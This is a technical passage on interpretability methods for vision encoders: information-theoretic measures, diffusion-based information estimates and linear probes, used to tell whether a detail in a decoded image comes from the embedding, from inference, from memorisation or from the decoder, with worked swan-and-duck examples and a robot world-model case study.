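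p(water | z, swan) = p(water | swan).

The species therefore explains the whole effect. If the encoder had also recorded the background, an ideal decoder would draw water for every swan on water and for no swan on grass. A difference between the groups could still come from another attribute, such as reeds, that was not held fixed.

To deal with this, the researcher in the second test replaces only the water in each photograph and checks whether the embedding moves further than it does when software redraws the same region without changing what it shows. If it does, the encoder responds to the water. Otherwise, the embedding's information about the water must come from correlation or memory.

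To test whether a detail is inferred or remembered, the researcher covers the water in photographs the encoder trained on, then passes them through that encoder and a reference encoder trained without them. Each encoder needs its own decoder or its own set of neighbours, because the two embedding spaces don't match. If the water can be recovered better than the baseline from both encoders' embeddings, it is being inferred from what remains visible. If it can be recovered only from the embeddings of the encoder that trained on the photographs, it is being remembered.

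A detail with a single source would give these results:

| Source of the detail | Linked to z when correlated attributes are fixed | Embedding moves when only the detail changes | Recovered when the detail is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the input | Yes | Yes | By neither encoder |
| Inferred from other attributes | No | No | By both encoders |
| Remembered from training | Only for training photographs | No | Only by the encoder that trained on the photograph |
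| Supplied by the decoder | No | No | By neither encoder |

Real details often have several sources. An encoder may respond to the water when it is visible and infer it from the swan when it isn't. The second test would then show a response, and the third would show recovery by both encoders. These results show how the encoder behaves with and without the water in view, and the researcher doesn't have to choose one source.

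For a large released encoder, there may be no reference encoder trained on similar data. Researchers can instead use a classifier that predicts the detail from the covered photographs, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues did. Photographs taken after the encoder's training ended are another control, because the encoder can't have memorised them. If it recovers covered details much more often from its training photographs than from comparable later ones, memorisation is the likely reason. Because different references so often give different results for the same photograph, researchers should use several, and report the share of photographs that show the effect rather than a verdict on a single picture.

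## Measuring how much information the embedding carries

The tests so far examine one attribute or one picture at a time. An apparent shortcut is to measure all the information in bits. If a decoded image contains more bits of detail than its embedding carries, the decoder must have supplied the difference.

The calculation starts with entropy, the average uncertainty about an attribute a before anyone has the embedding:

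H(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the attribute's possible values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and so do the species and the head direction in the running example. The sky has only 0.286 bits, because a guess of "clear" is right 95% of the time. The conditional entropy H(a|z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the embedding. Mutual information is the reduction:

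I(a; z) = H(a) − H(a|z)

It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over all embeddings. For water, "swan" gave 0.17 bits and "duck" gave 0.13, and the average is 0.147.

| | Entropy H(a) | Left open by the embedding, H(a\|z) | Mutual information I(a; z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| Clear sky | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Head direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

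Once the species is known, the embedding adds no information about the water, so I(water; z | species) = 0. Adding up the last column would therefore count some information twice. The embedding has two equally likely values and carries exactly 1 bit. We can attribute the whole bit to the species, or attribute 0.147 bits to the water first and the remaining 0.853 bits to the species.

### What a total in bits leaves out

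If water, sky and head direction vary independently among pictures of one species, the four attributes together have an entropy of 3.02 bits. The embedding supplies 1 bit, and subtracting that from the total correctly gives the 2.02 bits that an ideal decoder supplies.

But the total doesn't show which details the embedding contains. If the encoder recorded the head direction and ignored the species, the embedding would also carry 1 bit, so someone who knew only the total couldn't tell whether to trust the species or the head direction in the decoded image.

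With real photographs, fine texture can account for most of the information measured. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* measured how much information image generators store to turn noise into pictures. Much of it was about small-scale detail, such as the close match between neighbouring pixels in a texture. The information linking pictures to their class labels was about a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the total. In another experiment, an encoder learned two codes for handwritten digits, one for the decoder to use in the least noisy tenth of the process and one for the rest. The first code showed little grouping by digit, while the second formed clear clusters. An embedding of a bird photograph could likewise carry thousands of bits about the texture of the grass and none about the bird.

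Mutual information is also an average over observations, which Kamitani and Shirakawa distinguish from the evidence that a single observation provides. Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 shows a boat and the embedding always records it. The mutual information is only 0.011 bits because boats are so rare. But when a picture does show a boat, the embedding raises the probability of a boat from 0.1% to 100%, a gain of 10 bits.

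A count of bits is therefore useful only when it refers to a named attribute or a part of the picture.

### Nominal capacity and infinite information

An embedding of 2,048 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, but this nominal capacity is only an upper limit on the information it carries. If the species encoder output 2,048 copies of the same number, its embedding would still carry only 1 bit.

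The size of an embedding can have little effect on how much usable information it carries. In a benchmark by Li and colleagues, a language model answered questions about an image from its embedding. An embedding of 4,096 numbers scored 33.2%, and one of 2,048 numbers from a smaller model in the same family scored 32.9%. Another model's embedding of 2,048 numbers scored 29.2%, while a competing model's embedding of 1,536 numbers scored 31.2%. When the largest model received the question along with the image, its score rose to 65.6% with no change in the size of the embedding. Part of this gain may come from the decoder's training, which also differed.

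The mutual information between the whole image and its embedding, I(x; z), equals the embedding's entropy H(z), because the image fully determines z and so H(z|x) = 0. If the numbers in z vary continuously, this entropy is normally infinite, since each further binary digit of z adds about one more bit and a real number has infinitely many digits. Storing each number in 32 bits makes the entropy finite, but many of those bits are trailing digits that no decoder could use.

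Counting the different embeddings in a dataset doesn't measure how much information an embedding carries, because the size of the dataset limits the result. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimated the entropy of random strings of zeros and ones from 1,000 samples. The true entropy kept rising as the strings grew longer, but the estimate levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In the same way, any encoder that gives 50,000 photographs 50,000 different embeddings would produce an estimate of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

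The usual remedy is to add noise to z and measure what survives. If one number in the embedding is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the number carries

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

bits. That is 3.3 bits if the noise is 10% of the number's spread, and 6.6 bits if it is 1%. For 2,048 independent numbers, the totals are about 6,800 and 13,600 bits, so the answer doubles although the encoder is the same. For the species encoder, whose two embeddings can be far apart, both noise levels would give practically 1 bit.

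Sorting the numbers into bins has the same drawback, since the result depends on bin size (*To Compress or Not to Compress*, 2023). According to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023), such estimates often describe geometry instead of information. They mainly reflect how far apart the embeddings are relative to the noise or bin size.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) avoids the problem by studying networks with noise built into their layers. That isn't possible with an encoder that is already trained and frozen, so its users have to choose the noise to suit their purpose, as they do with the tolerance of the feasible set, and report their choice with the result.

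### A lower bound for one attribute

The simplest estimate concerns a single attribute and needs no image decoder. A researcher trains a predictor to output a probability q(a|z) for each value of the attribute, then tests it on held-out images. The log loss is the average of −log₂ q for the correct answers. With enough test images, it approaches

log loss = H(a|z) + average of KL(p(a|z) || q(a|z))

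The second term is the penalty for wrong probabilities, and it can't be negative. The log loss is therefore at least H(a|z), and

I(a; z) ≥ H(a) − log loss.

A perfect predictor of water has a log loss of 0.734 bits, which gives the full 0.147 bits. A predictor that is overconfident about swans, giving water a probability of 99% instead of 90%, has a log loss of 0.839 bits, so the bound falls to 0.043. Poor predictors can make the bound too low, even negative, but they can't make it too high except through sampling error. With 1,000 held-out pictures, the standard error for the perfect predictor is about 0.02 bits.

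Accuracy would not show the effect at all. Without the embedding, the best strategy is to always guess "water", which is right 70% of the time. Someone who has the embedding can guess "water" for swans and be right 90% of the time, but can be right only 50% of the time for ducks, so the average is still 70%.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) used a different estimator on noisy photographs from two collections, one with 10 classes and one with 100. With a frozen ResNet-20 encoder, the estimates were about 3 and 4 bits and hardly changed as the number of photographs grew. Identifying the class exactly would take 3.3 bits for 10 classes and 6.6 bits for 100. The researchers treat their estimates as a ceiling set by the data and attribute the large gap for 100 classes to similarity between the classes. But the encoder may also have lost some of the differences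 between classes, and a better encoder might give estimates above that ceiling.

*Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) used three methods to estimate how much information each layer of a frozen vision network retains about the label and about the whole image. It reports consistent trends across the three methods. This agreement is stronger evidence for labels than for whole images, because at least two of the methods learn lower bounds, which can't measure large amounts of information.

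McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved this for any method that promises a correct lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever the data. Given N samples, with N at least 50, such a method will almost always report no more than

2 ln N + 5

nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. With 1.28 million photographs, the limit is 33 nats, or 48 bits. To guarantee 65,536 bits, a researcher would need a number of photographs nearly 10,000 digits long.

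The reason is that N samples without a repeat look much the same whether they come from endless possibilities or from a list whose length is some multiple of N². A method that must be right in both cases can't guarantee more than the entropy of the list, which is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. This limit rules out a guaranteed measurement of everything a detailed embedding contains, but it doesn't affect the bound for water, which can't exceed 0.881 bits anyway.

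McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The result can be large with a feasible number of samples, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Estimating information with a diffusion decoder

A diffusion decoder can provide a difference of this kind for the whole image. The method rests on a theorem that Guo, Shamai and Verdú published in 2005, long before image generators used diffusion. Mix an image with random noise of variance 1:

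noisy image = √snr · x + noise

Here snr is the signal-to-noise ratio. Let mmse(x|snr) be the smallest average squared error that anyone can achieve when estimating x from the noisy image, and mmse(x|snr, z) the smallest error with the embedding as well. The theorem says that as snr rises, the noisy image gains information about x at a rate of half the first error, in nats. For someone who already has z, the rate is half the second error. The difference between the rates is the rate at which the noisy image gains information about z, because the noise itself has nothing to do with z. Adding up this difference over all noise levels gives

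I(x; z) = ½ ∫ [mmse(x|snr) − mmse(x|snr, z)] d snr

with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

Suppose the picture is a single pixel with the value 1 for a swan and −1 for a duck. With the embedding, the error is 0 at every noise level. Without it, the error starts at 1, because noise hides the pixel and the best estimate is the average, 0. The error then falls towards 0 as the noise decreases. Half the area under this curve is ln 2 nats (about 0.693), or 1 bit.

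Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, turned the formula into a practical method for existing generators. A decoder trained with a null signal can make both estimates:

1. Take a real image and its embedding, pick a noise level and add noise.
2. Have the decoder estimate the noise twice, once with the embedding and once with the null signal.
3. Subtract the first squared error from the second.
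4. Repeat for many random noises and noise levels, and combine the results with the weights that the integral requires.

The decoder only has to denoise real images, so nobody has to judge whether generated pictures look convincing. The weights matter because an ordinary training loss doesn't measure information. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) notes that the final training error of a similar generator is not measured in nats.

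For a noise-free encoder with continuous images, the integral, like H(z), can be infinite. Stopping it at a chosen snr gives the information that z shares with a slightly noisy copy of the image. This information is finite, and the chosen snr specifies the noise level.

Kong and colleagues also use a second version of the formula. For ideal decoders, the gap between the two errors equals the average squared distance between the two estimates. This version is less noisy and never negative, but it doesn't compare either estimate with the real image. If an imperfect decoder turns the swan's head whenever the embedding changes, the two estimates differ and the formula counts the difference as information, even if the direction is wrong half the time. In the first version, wrong guesses would increase the error of the estimate made with the embedding and lower the result. Comparing the two versions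 is a useful check on the decoder.

### How accurate the diffusion estimate is

In *MMG*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on 40 artificial problems with known answers. They trained the network with the null signal half the time and concentrated on the noise levels where its error was falling fastest. Their best variant, which used the squared distance between estimates, succeeded on 39 problems, compared with 35 for an earlier diffusion method. It also passed consistency tests on handwritten digits, including one where the information from two unrelated digits had to be twice that from one.

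The method was less accurate when there was a lot of information to measure. On a problem with a true value of 9.90, the better of two reported estimates was 8.08. The squared-distance version tends to be too low in such cases because trained networks smooth out differences between the ideal estimates. Estimates can also be too high. On one problem with many extreme values, the first version averaged 0.77 when the true value was 0.45, and its estimates varied widely between runs.

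Kong et al. and Yu et al. both acknowledge that the result is not a bound. A trained decoder makes larger errors than an ideal one, both with and without the embedding, and the two excess errors enter the formula with opposite signs. If the decoder was trained too little on the null signal, its error without the embedding would be too large everywhere, including in the sky, so the embedding would seem to encode the sky.

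Using other images' embeddings in place of the null signal would inflate the result, because a misleading embedding produces a larger error than no embedding, although they make a good baseline for counting attributes. In the one-pixel example under heavy noise, the estimate without an embedding is 0, with a squared error of 1. With a random embedding, the estimate is 1 or −1, and the squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. A better check is to train a decoder of the same design on shuffled pairs of images and embeddings, for which the estimated information should be zero.

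Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, applied the method to image embeddings by replacing the image in the formula with the embedding. They added noise to grids of DINOv2 features and measured how much a class label, an outline mask of the object and a drawing of its edges helped a network restore the grids. To avoid counting shared information twice, they added the descriptions in that order and measured what the mask contributed beyond the class and what the edges contributed beyond both.

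On a logarithmic scale of signal-to-noise ratio, the contribution of the class peaked at −3.75, the mask at −2.75 and the edges at −1.75. Information about the class can therefore be detected under heavier noise than information about edges. With a generous tolerance, the class could still count as encoded while the edges count as lost. In a model that worked on pixels, however, the mask peaked under heavier noise than the class.

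The peaks for DINOv2 were the same in networks of 132 million and 842 million parameters. When Pan and colleagues put the mask before the class, both peaks moved but the class still came first. The estimated amount of information is less certain than this order. At very low noise, trained networks make larger errors than they should, which can bias the integral upwards or keep it from converging. Pan and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the reliable range and extended it. They also report that starting from an existing network instead of training from scratch can change the conclusions.

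### Maps of where the embedding helps

A squared error is a sum over pixels, so the information can be split the same way. For pixel j,

I_j = ½ ∫ [error of pixel j without z − error of pixel j with z] d snr

and the values of all pixels add up to the total. Plotted as an image, they form a map of where the embedding helps. In the running example, the map would be bright at the bird and fainter at the background, where the species makes water more or less likely. It would be dark in the sky.

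Kong and colleagues made such maps with Stable Diffusion, using words from a caption in place of an image embedding. They also measured how much information a word adds when the decoder already has the rest of the caption. The map for "airplane" was nearly empty when the caption also contained "turboprop", because "turboprop" already implies an airplane. They then removed words from captions and edited the photographs to match. Their measure predicted how much a photograph changed better than the network's attention did, though attention is a common indicator of which words a network is using. For example, "bed" added little information to a caption about a woman in a hospital, and removing it changed almost nothing in the photograph.

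The maps emphasise distinctive parts of objects, such as faces, rather than simply outlining them, and can include surroundings such as an aeroplane's vapour trail. When used to find an object's outline, they scored 33.6% on a measure of overlap, compared with 35.4% for attention maps and 14.9% for marking the whole picture. Combining the information and attention maps gave 42.8%. The maps are also coarser than they look, because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and Kong and colleagues enlarged the result.

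A pixel's value on the map is only its share of the total. Suppose an encoder records which of two directions the head faces, and the head covers 500 pixels in either position. The 1 bit is then spread over 1,000 pixels at 0.001 bits each, although any one of those pixels would reveal the direction. A large, faint area on the map can therefore represent a detail that the embedding fully determines.

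Some information also depends on more than one attribute. The encoder that records only whether the bird's head points towards the light gives 1 bit about the head, but only to someone who knows where the light is. *DiffusionPID* (2024) extends the pixel maps to pairs of words in a prompt, separating what only one word contributes, what both contribute, and what only their combination contributes.

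The maps follow the statistical meaning of "encoded", so the water is faintly bright although the encoder doesn't respond to it.

### Information that a given predictor can use

Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited computing power could learn from the data. By this measure, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the message is useless to anyone without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to argue for a measure that depends on who is reading the data.

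They first choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(a|z) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve with the embedding, and H_V(a) the lowest without it. The usable information is

I_V(z → a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a|z)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors that assume normal errors of fixed size, it is the variance that a linear regression explains. For water in the running example, the regression explains 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21, the same share of 0.19 as before.

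The formula resembles the lower bound for one attribute, but it is meant to measure only the information that a predictor with given limits can extract. In the lower bound, a weak predictor is a flaw because it leads to an underestimate of the information the embedding carries about the attribute.

Suppose an encoder stores the species in two numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, which are equal for swans and different for ducks. A linear predictor can't use them to predict the species, so the usable information is 0. The product of the two numbers is 1 for swans and −1 for ducks, so replacing them with their product raises the usable information to one bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. This makes usable information a good measure for encoders, whose purpose is to make the content of an image easier to use.

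Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for suitably simple families, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of images, so using four times as many images halves the error. The proof requires an upper limit on the log loss. The guarantee also depends on the complexity of the family, so it may be too loose to help for a large neural network.

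Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as following the same principle, with a language model as the predictor and a percentage score in place of bits. Their tests show that the score depends on the predictor. Enlarging the language model from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters raised the score on one set of questions from 34.8% to 36.8%. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a model trained on 25,000 conversations scored 30.7%, while one trained on all 738,000 for the same number of steps scored 57.0%. The encoder was the same throughout, so the embeddings already contained the extra information that the higher-scoring models used.

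Scores also depended on the kind of content. The best score from embeddings made without the question was 62.7% for natural scenes, 23.7% for text in photographs and 15.2% for documents. A model that received the image itself scored above 80% on all three. A street scene decoded from an embedding made without the question could therefore have the right general layout but invented words on its signs.

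A decoder's reconstruction error can also serve as a rough measure of usable information. *ReMem (2025)* trained a small decoder to rebuild images from the last layer of vision transformers, a common type of image encoder. It compared errors only between models whose last layers are the same size, to keep the comparison fair. The decoder trained for only 2,000 steps, so its error reflects how much information a small network can quickly learn to use.

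### Defining a code by what can be recovered

Onoo and colleagues go further and use recovery to define a representation. They define an image's readout representation as the set of all embeddings from which a chosen readout procedure recovers that image. This differs from the feasible set, which contains the many images that share one embedding.

They measure the set by adding more and more noise to an image's features until the readout can no longer recover the image. The representation size is the largest distance from the original features at which recovery still succeeds. It can be measured for one image and for an encoder without noise, two cases where mutual information has the problems described above. It can also help choose a noise level for measuring mutual information, since smaller differences don't affect what the readout recovers.

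Photographs that the network VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than those it got wrong, especially in later layers, though each group had only eight photographs. Images of random noise had a representation size of zero in every layer. The readout in most of these experiments was a search that used a deep image prior, which favours natural images, so part of this difference may come from the readout.

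A large representation size means that the code is robust, but not that it contains a lot of information. If the species encoder outputs 2,048 ones for a swan and 2,048 negative ones for a duck, a readout can recover the species despite very heavy noise, but the embedding still carries only 1 bit.

The definition also allows invented details, because it only requires the encoder and readout to tell some inputs apart correctly. Suppose a decoder always draws swans facing left and ducks facing right. It draws the correct head direction for a left-facing swan and a right-facing duck, which is enough for the embedding to count as representing direction, even though the mutual information is 0 and the decoder is right only half of the time. To tell recovered details from invented ones, a researcher still has to compare how often the readout is right with how often it would be right without the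 embedding.

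## When a linear probe and a decoded image disagree

A linear probe is the simplest way to test whether an embedding predicts an attribute better than guessing. It predicts one named attribute from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, without producing an image. When its result conflicts with what a decoded image seems to show, the conflict can help a researcher find out whether the detail came from the embedding or the decoder.

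To train a probe, researchers collect images for which they know the attribute's value a and run them through the frozen encoder. They then fit the weights w and the constant b in

â = w · z + b

where w · z multiplies each number in z by its own weight and adds up the results. For a numerical attribute such as position, a common method is ridge regression, which picks the w and b that minimise

Σ (a − â)² + λ‖w‖²

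over the training images. The second term keeps the weights small, so a probe with hundreds of weights is less likely to fit coincidences. For a yes-or-no attribute, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

The score comes from images that the probe did not train on. For a yes-or-no attribute, it is usually accuracy. For a number, it is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of a)

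which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than giving the average every time. On new images it can be negative.

A pixel decoder or language model attached to an encoder can supply content of its own, which Liu (2026) calls the "attribution problem" in *Probing the Latent World*. A linear probe has no image prior, so if the embedding contains nothing useful, the best it can do is give the same answer every time. Researchers can also check a probe's answers against thousands of labels, while a person looking at decoded pictures usually judges only a few.

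Accuracy can still mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In the running example, the embedding carries 0.147 bits of information about the water, but the best probe for water is right only 70% of the time. Always answering "water" would do just as well. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the probe's accuracy on pictures with the attribute and on pictures without it, so a constant answer always scores 50%.

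| Attribute | Best accuracy | Accuracy of the commoner answer | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Water | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Clear sky | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Head direction | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 74% comes from a probe that outputs "water" for swans and "no water" for ducks. It is right for 64% of the pictures with water and 83% of those without.

### The four combinations

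A probe can succeed or fail, and a detail can stay the same or vary across samples decoded from one embedding.

| Linear probe | Detail in the samples | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Stable | The embedding fixes the detail, or the probe and the decoder both infer it from something correlated | Try images that break the correlation |
| Succeeds | Varies | The decoder ignores part of the embedding, the embedding only makes the detail more likely, or the probe recognises scenes it trained on | Score the probe on new scenes, then compare its probabilities with the sample frequencies |
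| Fails | Stable | The detail is common in all images, the samples vary too little, or the embedding stores the detail in a nonlinear form | Draw samples without the embedding, then train a nonlinear probe |
| Fails | Varies | The embedding lacks the detail, or neither the probe nor the decoder can use it | Change the detail in the input and measure how far the embedding moves |

Agreement between a probe and a decoder is weaker evidence than it seems, because both often learn from similar images and can infer the water from the swan. A detail that stays the same across decoded images should also match the original. If a probe can recover the direction of the swan's head from the embedding but the decoder draws every swan facing left, the error comes from the decoder.

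When the probe succeeds but the detail varies between decoded images, the two results may not conflict. For example, if a well-trained probe gives a 90% probability of water for the embedding of "swan", an ideal decoder would draw water in 90% of its samples. A decoder that drew water in only 70%, the proportion in all pictures, would not be using the information that the probe uses.

Once the score allows for imbalance, the clear sky belongs in the third row of the table. The direction of the head belongs in the fourth row, where the test uses neither a probe nor a decoder, so a weak probe or decoder can't make it fail.

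### A misplaced box in a robot's world model

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report probe and decoder results that seem to disagree about a box. They trained a model called LeWAM, which chooses a robot's actions and predicts how the scene will change. Its encoder reduces each frame to 384 numbers, and the training doesn't use an image decoder.

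The team added two grey boxes to each of five simulated robot-arm tasks. The boxes were larger than the objects the arm had to handle, and they wobbled without affecting the task, so a model that keeps only what matters should ignore them. The team then fitted ridge probes for the state of the task, such as the positions of the gripper and the object, and for the positions of the boxes. They scored the probes on held-out episodes. These are the results for Lift, a task in which the arm picks up an object:

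| Model | What shaped its embedding | Task state, R² | Boxes, R² | Boxes, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | Predicting embeddings and actions | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| LeWorldModel | Predicting embeddings | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Dreamer | Reconstructing images | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RecWAM | Reconstructing images, then predicting frames and actions | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Hegde and colleagues also fitted the same regression to shuffled targets, which paired each embedding with the wrong positions. The score was at or below zero for every model and task, so a fault in the scoring is unlikely to have produced the high values. RecWAM's 0.86 is an equally useful control, because it shows that this kind of probe can find the boxes when an embedding records them linearly.

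Hegde and colleagues trained LeWAM, froze it, and then trained a plain convolutional decoder on its embeddings. In images decoded from LeWAM's predictions for Lift, the boxes are sometimes missing or misplaced. They believe that a misplaced box is "an artifact of the decoder hallucinating".

This explanation is plausible. Every Lift scene contains the boxes, so the decoder can learn to draw them without information from the embedding. Only their position is in question, and the decoder got it wrong. If it had extracted the position in a form the linear probe missed, it should have drawn them in the right place.

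This decoder is a plain regression network with no random input, so it doesn't hallucinate by drawing a random sample. If it was trained on squared error, it should output an average over the possible box positions. When the box stays close to one spot, that average could look like a fairly solid box near the middle of its range, which would be the wrong place in most frames. The decoder could also have memorised which box positions went with which arm positions, since there were only 200 demonstrations per task. Comparing the decoded boxes with the average training frame could help separate the two explanations. A box that always appears where it does in the average frame probably comes from averaging, while one that jumps between definite positions suggests memorisation.

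The world model is another possible source of the error. The probes tested the encoder's output for real frames, but the misplaced boxes appeared in pictures that included predicted frames. If the encoder had recorded the boxes in a nonlinear form, the prediction step could have moved them. Decoding only embeddings of real frames would show whether the boxes are wrong before prediction.

The R² of 0.00 ± 0.05, where the range describes five training runs, overstates the probe's performance because the team replaced negative scores with 0. The squared error was 1.20 on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, so the actual R² was about −0.2. The probe did worse than a constant guess on new episodes, probably because it had fitted coincidences in the training episodes.

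Yet the correlation between predicted and true positions was above zero, at 0.16 ± 0.04. Even with the best rescaling, the predictions could explain less than 3% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation. The correlation was 0.20 in a second task, Can, and within 0.03 of zero in the other three arm tasks. LeWAM's embeddings may therefore contain a faint linear trace of the boxes in two tasks, or the held-out episodes may happen to share a pattern with the training episodes.

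A linear probe can't rule out information that the embedding encodes nonlinearly, but a researcher could test for it directly in the simulator. They could render the same scene twice with a box in two different places, pass both frames through the encoder, and compare the change in the embedding with the change caused by a small movement of the arm. If moving the box has almost no effect on the embedding in many scenes, the embedding doesn't contain the box's position.

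The other tasks show why researchers shouldn't infer what an embedding contains from how the model was trained. Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing images, scored 0.81 for the boxes in Lift but only 0.01 in Can and 0.00 in Transport, a task with two arms.

### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe can learn to recognise its training examples instead of reading the attribute from the embedding. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this using word embeddings from the language model ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and used that label wherever the word occurred. The embeddings can't contain these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising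 its label.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so its flexibility mostly helped it memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column selectivity and prefer probes with high selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut accuracy on random labels to 80.6% but hardly changed accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to limit what a network memorises, didn't reliably help.

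Others agree that probes need controls but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike the real one. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the embeddings. This number also reflects how hard the probe is to learn, so a probe that has to memorise its labels scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

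A probe can exploit near-duplicate frames, as LePlanner's PushT decoder probably did, even though photographs don't recur as words do. Researchers can prevent this by keeping related images together when they divide the data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity records how a worker and an excavator are related in a scene. It used 355 pairs of images and put both images of each pair in either the training data or the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scene.

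A linear probe can succeed even on an encoder that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew scenes with four people and two animals and probed for their 12 position coordinates. The average R² was 0.88 for the image encoder DINOv3. For an untrained copy with random weights, it was 0.33 with the same penalty on large probe weights and 0.66 when they tuned the penalty. In theory, if a random network has enough outputs, some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth property of the input.

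The probe succeeds on the untrained encoder's embeddings because they do contain information about the positions, so a high score doesn't show that training taught the encoder to record position. The positions explained 18% of the variance of the trained encoder's embeddings but only 2% of the untrained one's. A decoder could easily fail to use a detail that accounts for so little of the variation in z, and the detail would then vary across the decoder's samples even though a probe could recover it.

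Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on scenes in another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy, so part of the probes' success depended on the style.

Correlated attributes are harder to detect, because they can produce a high score on new images too. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on features from a ResNet-50. They collected pictures without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to tell them from ordinary pictures without a horse. Although they were trained without any pictures of the object, such probes detected it with 74% accuracy on average across the 148 objects, compared with 81% for the normal probes and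 50% for guessing.

The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from things that tend to appear with the object. But each probe had only 50 examples with the object and 50 without, which may be too few to separate a horse from its usual surroundings.

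One remedy is to score the probe on each combination of attributes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) does this for Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, and reports the accuracy for the worst-scoring group. In the swan and duck example, the probe with a balanced accuracy of 74% for water predicts water for every swan and no water for every duck. It is wrong about every swan without water and every duck on water, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. From this score, unlike the average, a reader can tell that the probe detects the bird and not the water.

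### When a probe misses what is there

A linear probe may fail only because the attribute can't be read as a weighted sum of the embedding's values. The usual next step is to train a small network on the same embeddings. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats a gap in accuracy between a linear probe and a two-layer network as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The control tasks matter even more for the network because it can memorise labels more easily.

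A linear probe can also do poorly because of how researchers express the attribute as a number. An object turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree, but the two numbers are far apart. A probe that predicts the angle might therefore score poorly even if the embedding records the direction perfectly. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle avoids this problem.

In PushT, which Hegde and colleagues also used, the decoder put the T-shaped block in the right place but blurred its rotation, even for real frames. Hegde and colleagues probed for the block's angle, the block's position and the robot's position, and report an average R² of 0.81 for the three. This average can't show whether the embedding lacks the rotation, but a separate score for the angle would, if the probe used a suitable description of the angle.

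A linear probe can fail even on attributes that the embedding stores linearly. Encoders may pack more attributes into an embedding than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The attributes then interfere with each other, and Kutluozen and colleagues warn that this can make a probe fail.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that can help connect a probe's result with a decoder's. It starts with a linear decoder, which is in effect a separate linear probe for every pixel. It then trains a series of larger decoders that start from the linear solution and learn corrections to it. If a box appears in the right place only in pictures from the larger decoders, the embedding probably encodes its position nonlinearly. The method also trains decoders on shuffled targets to measure how much they can fit when the embeddings carry no information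 about the targets.

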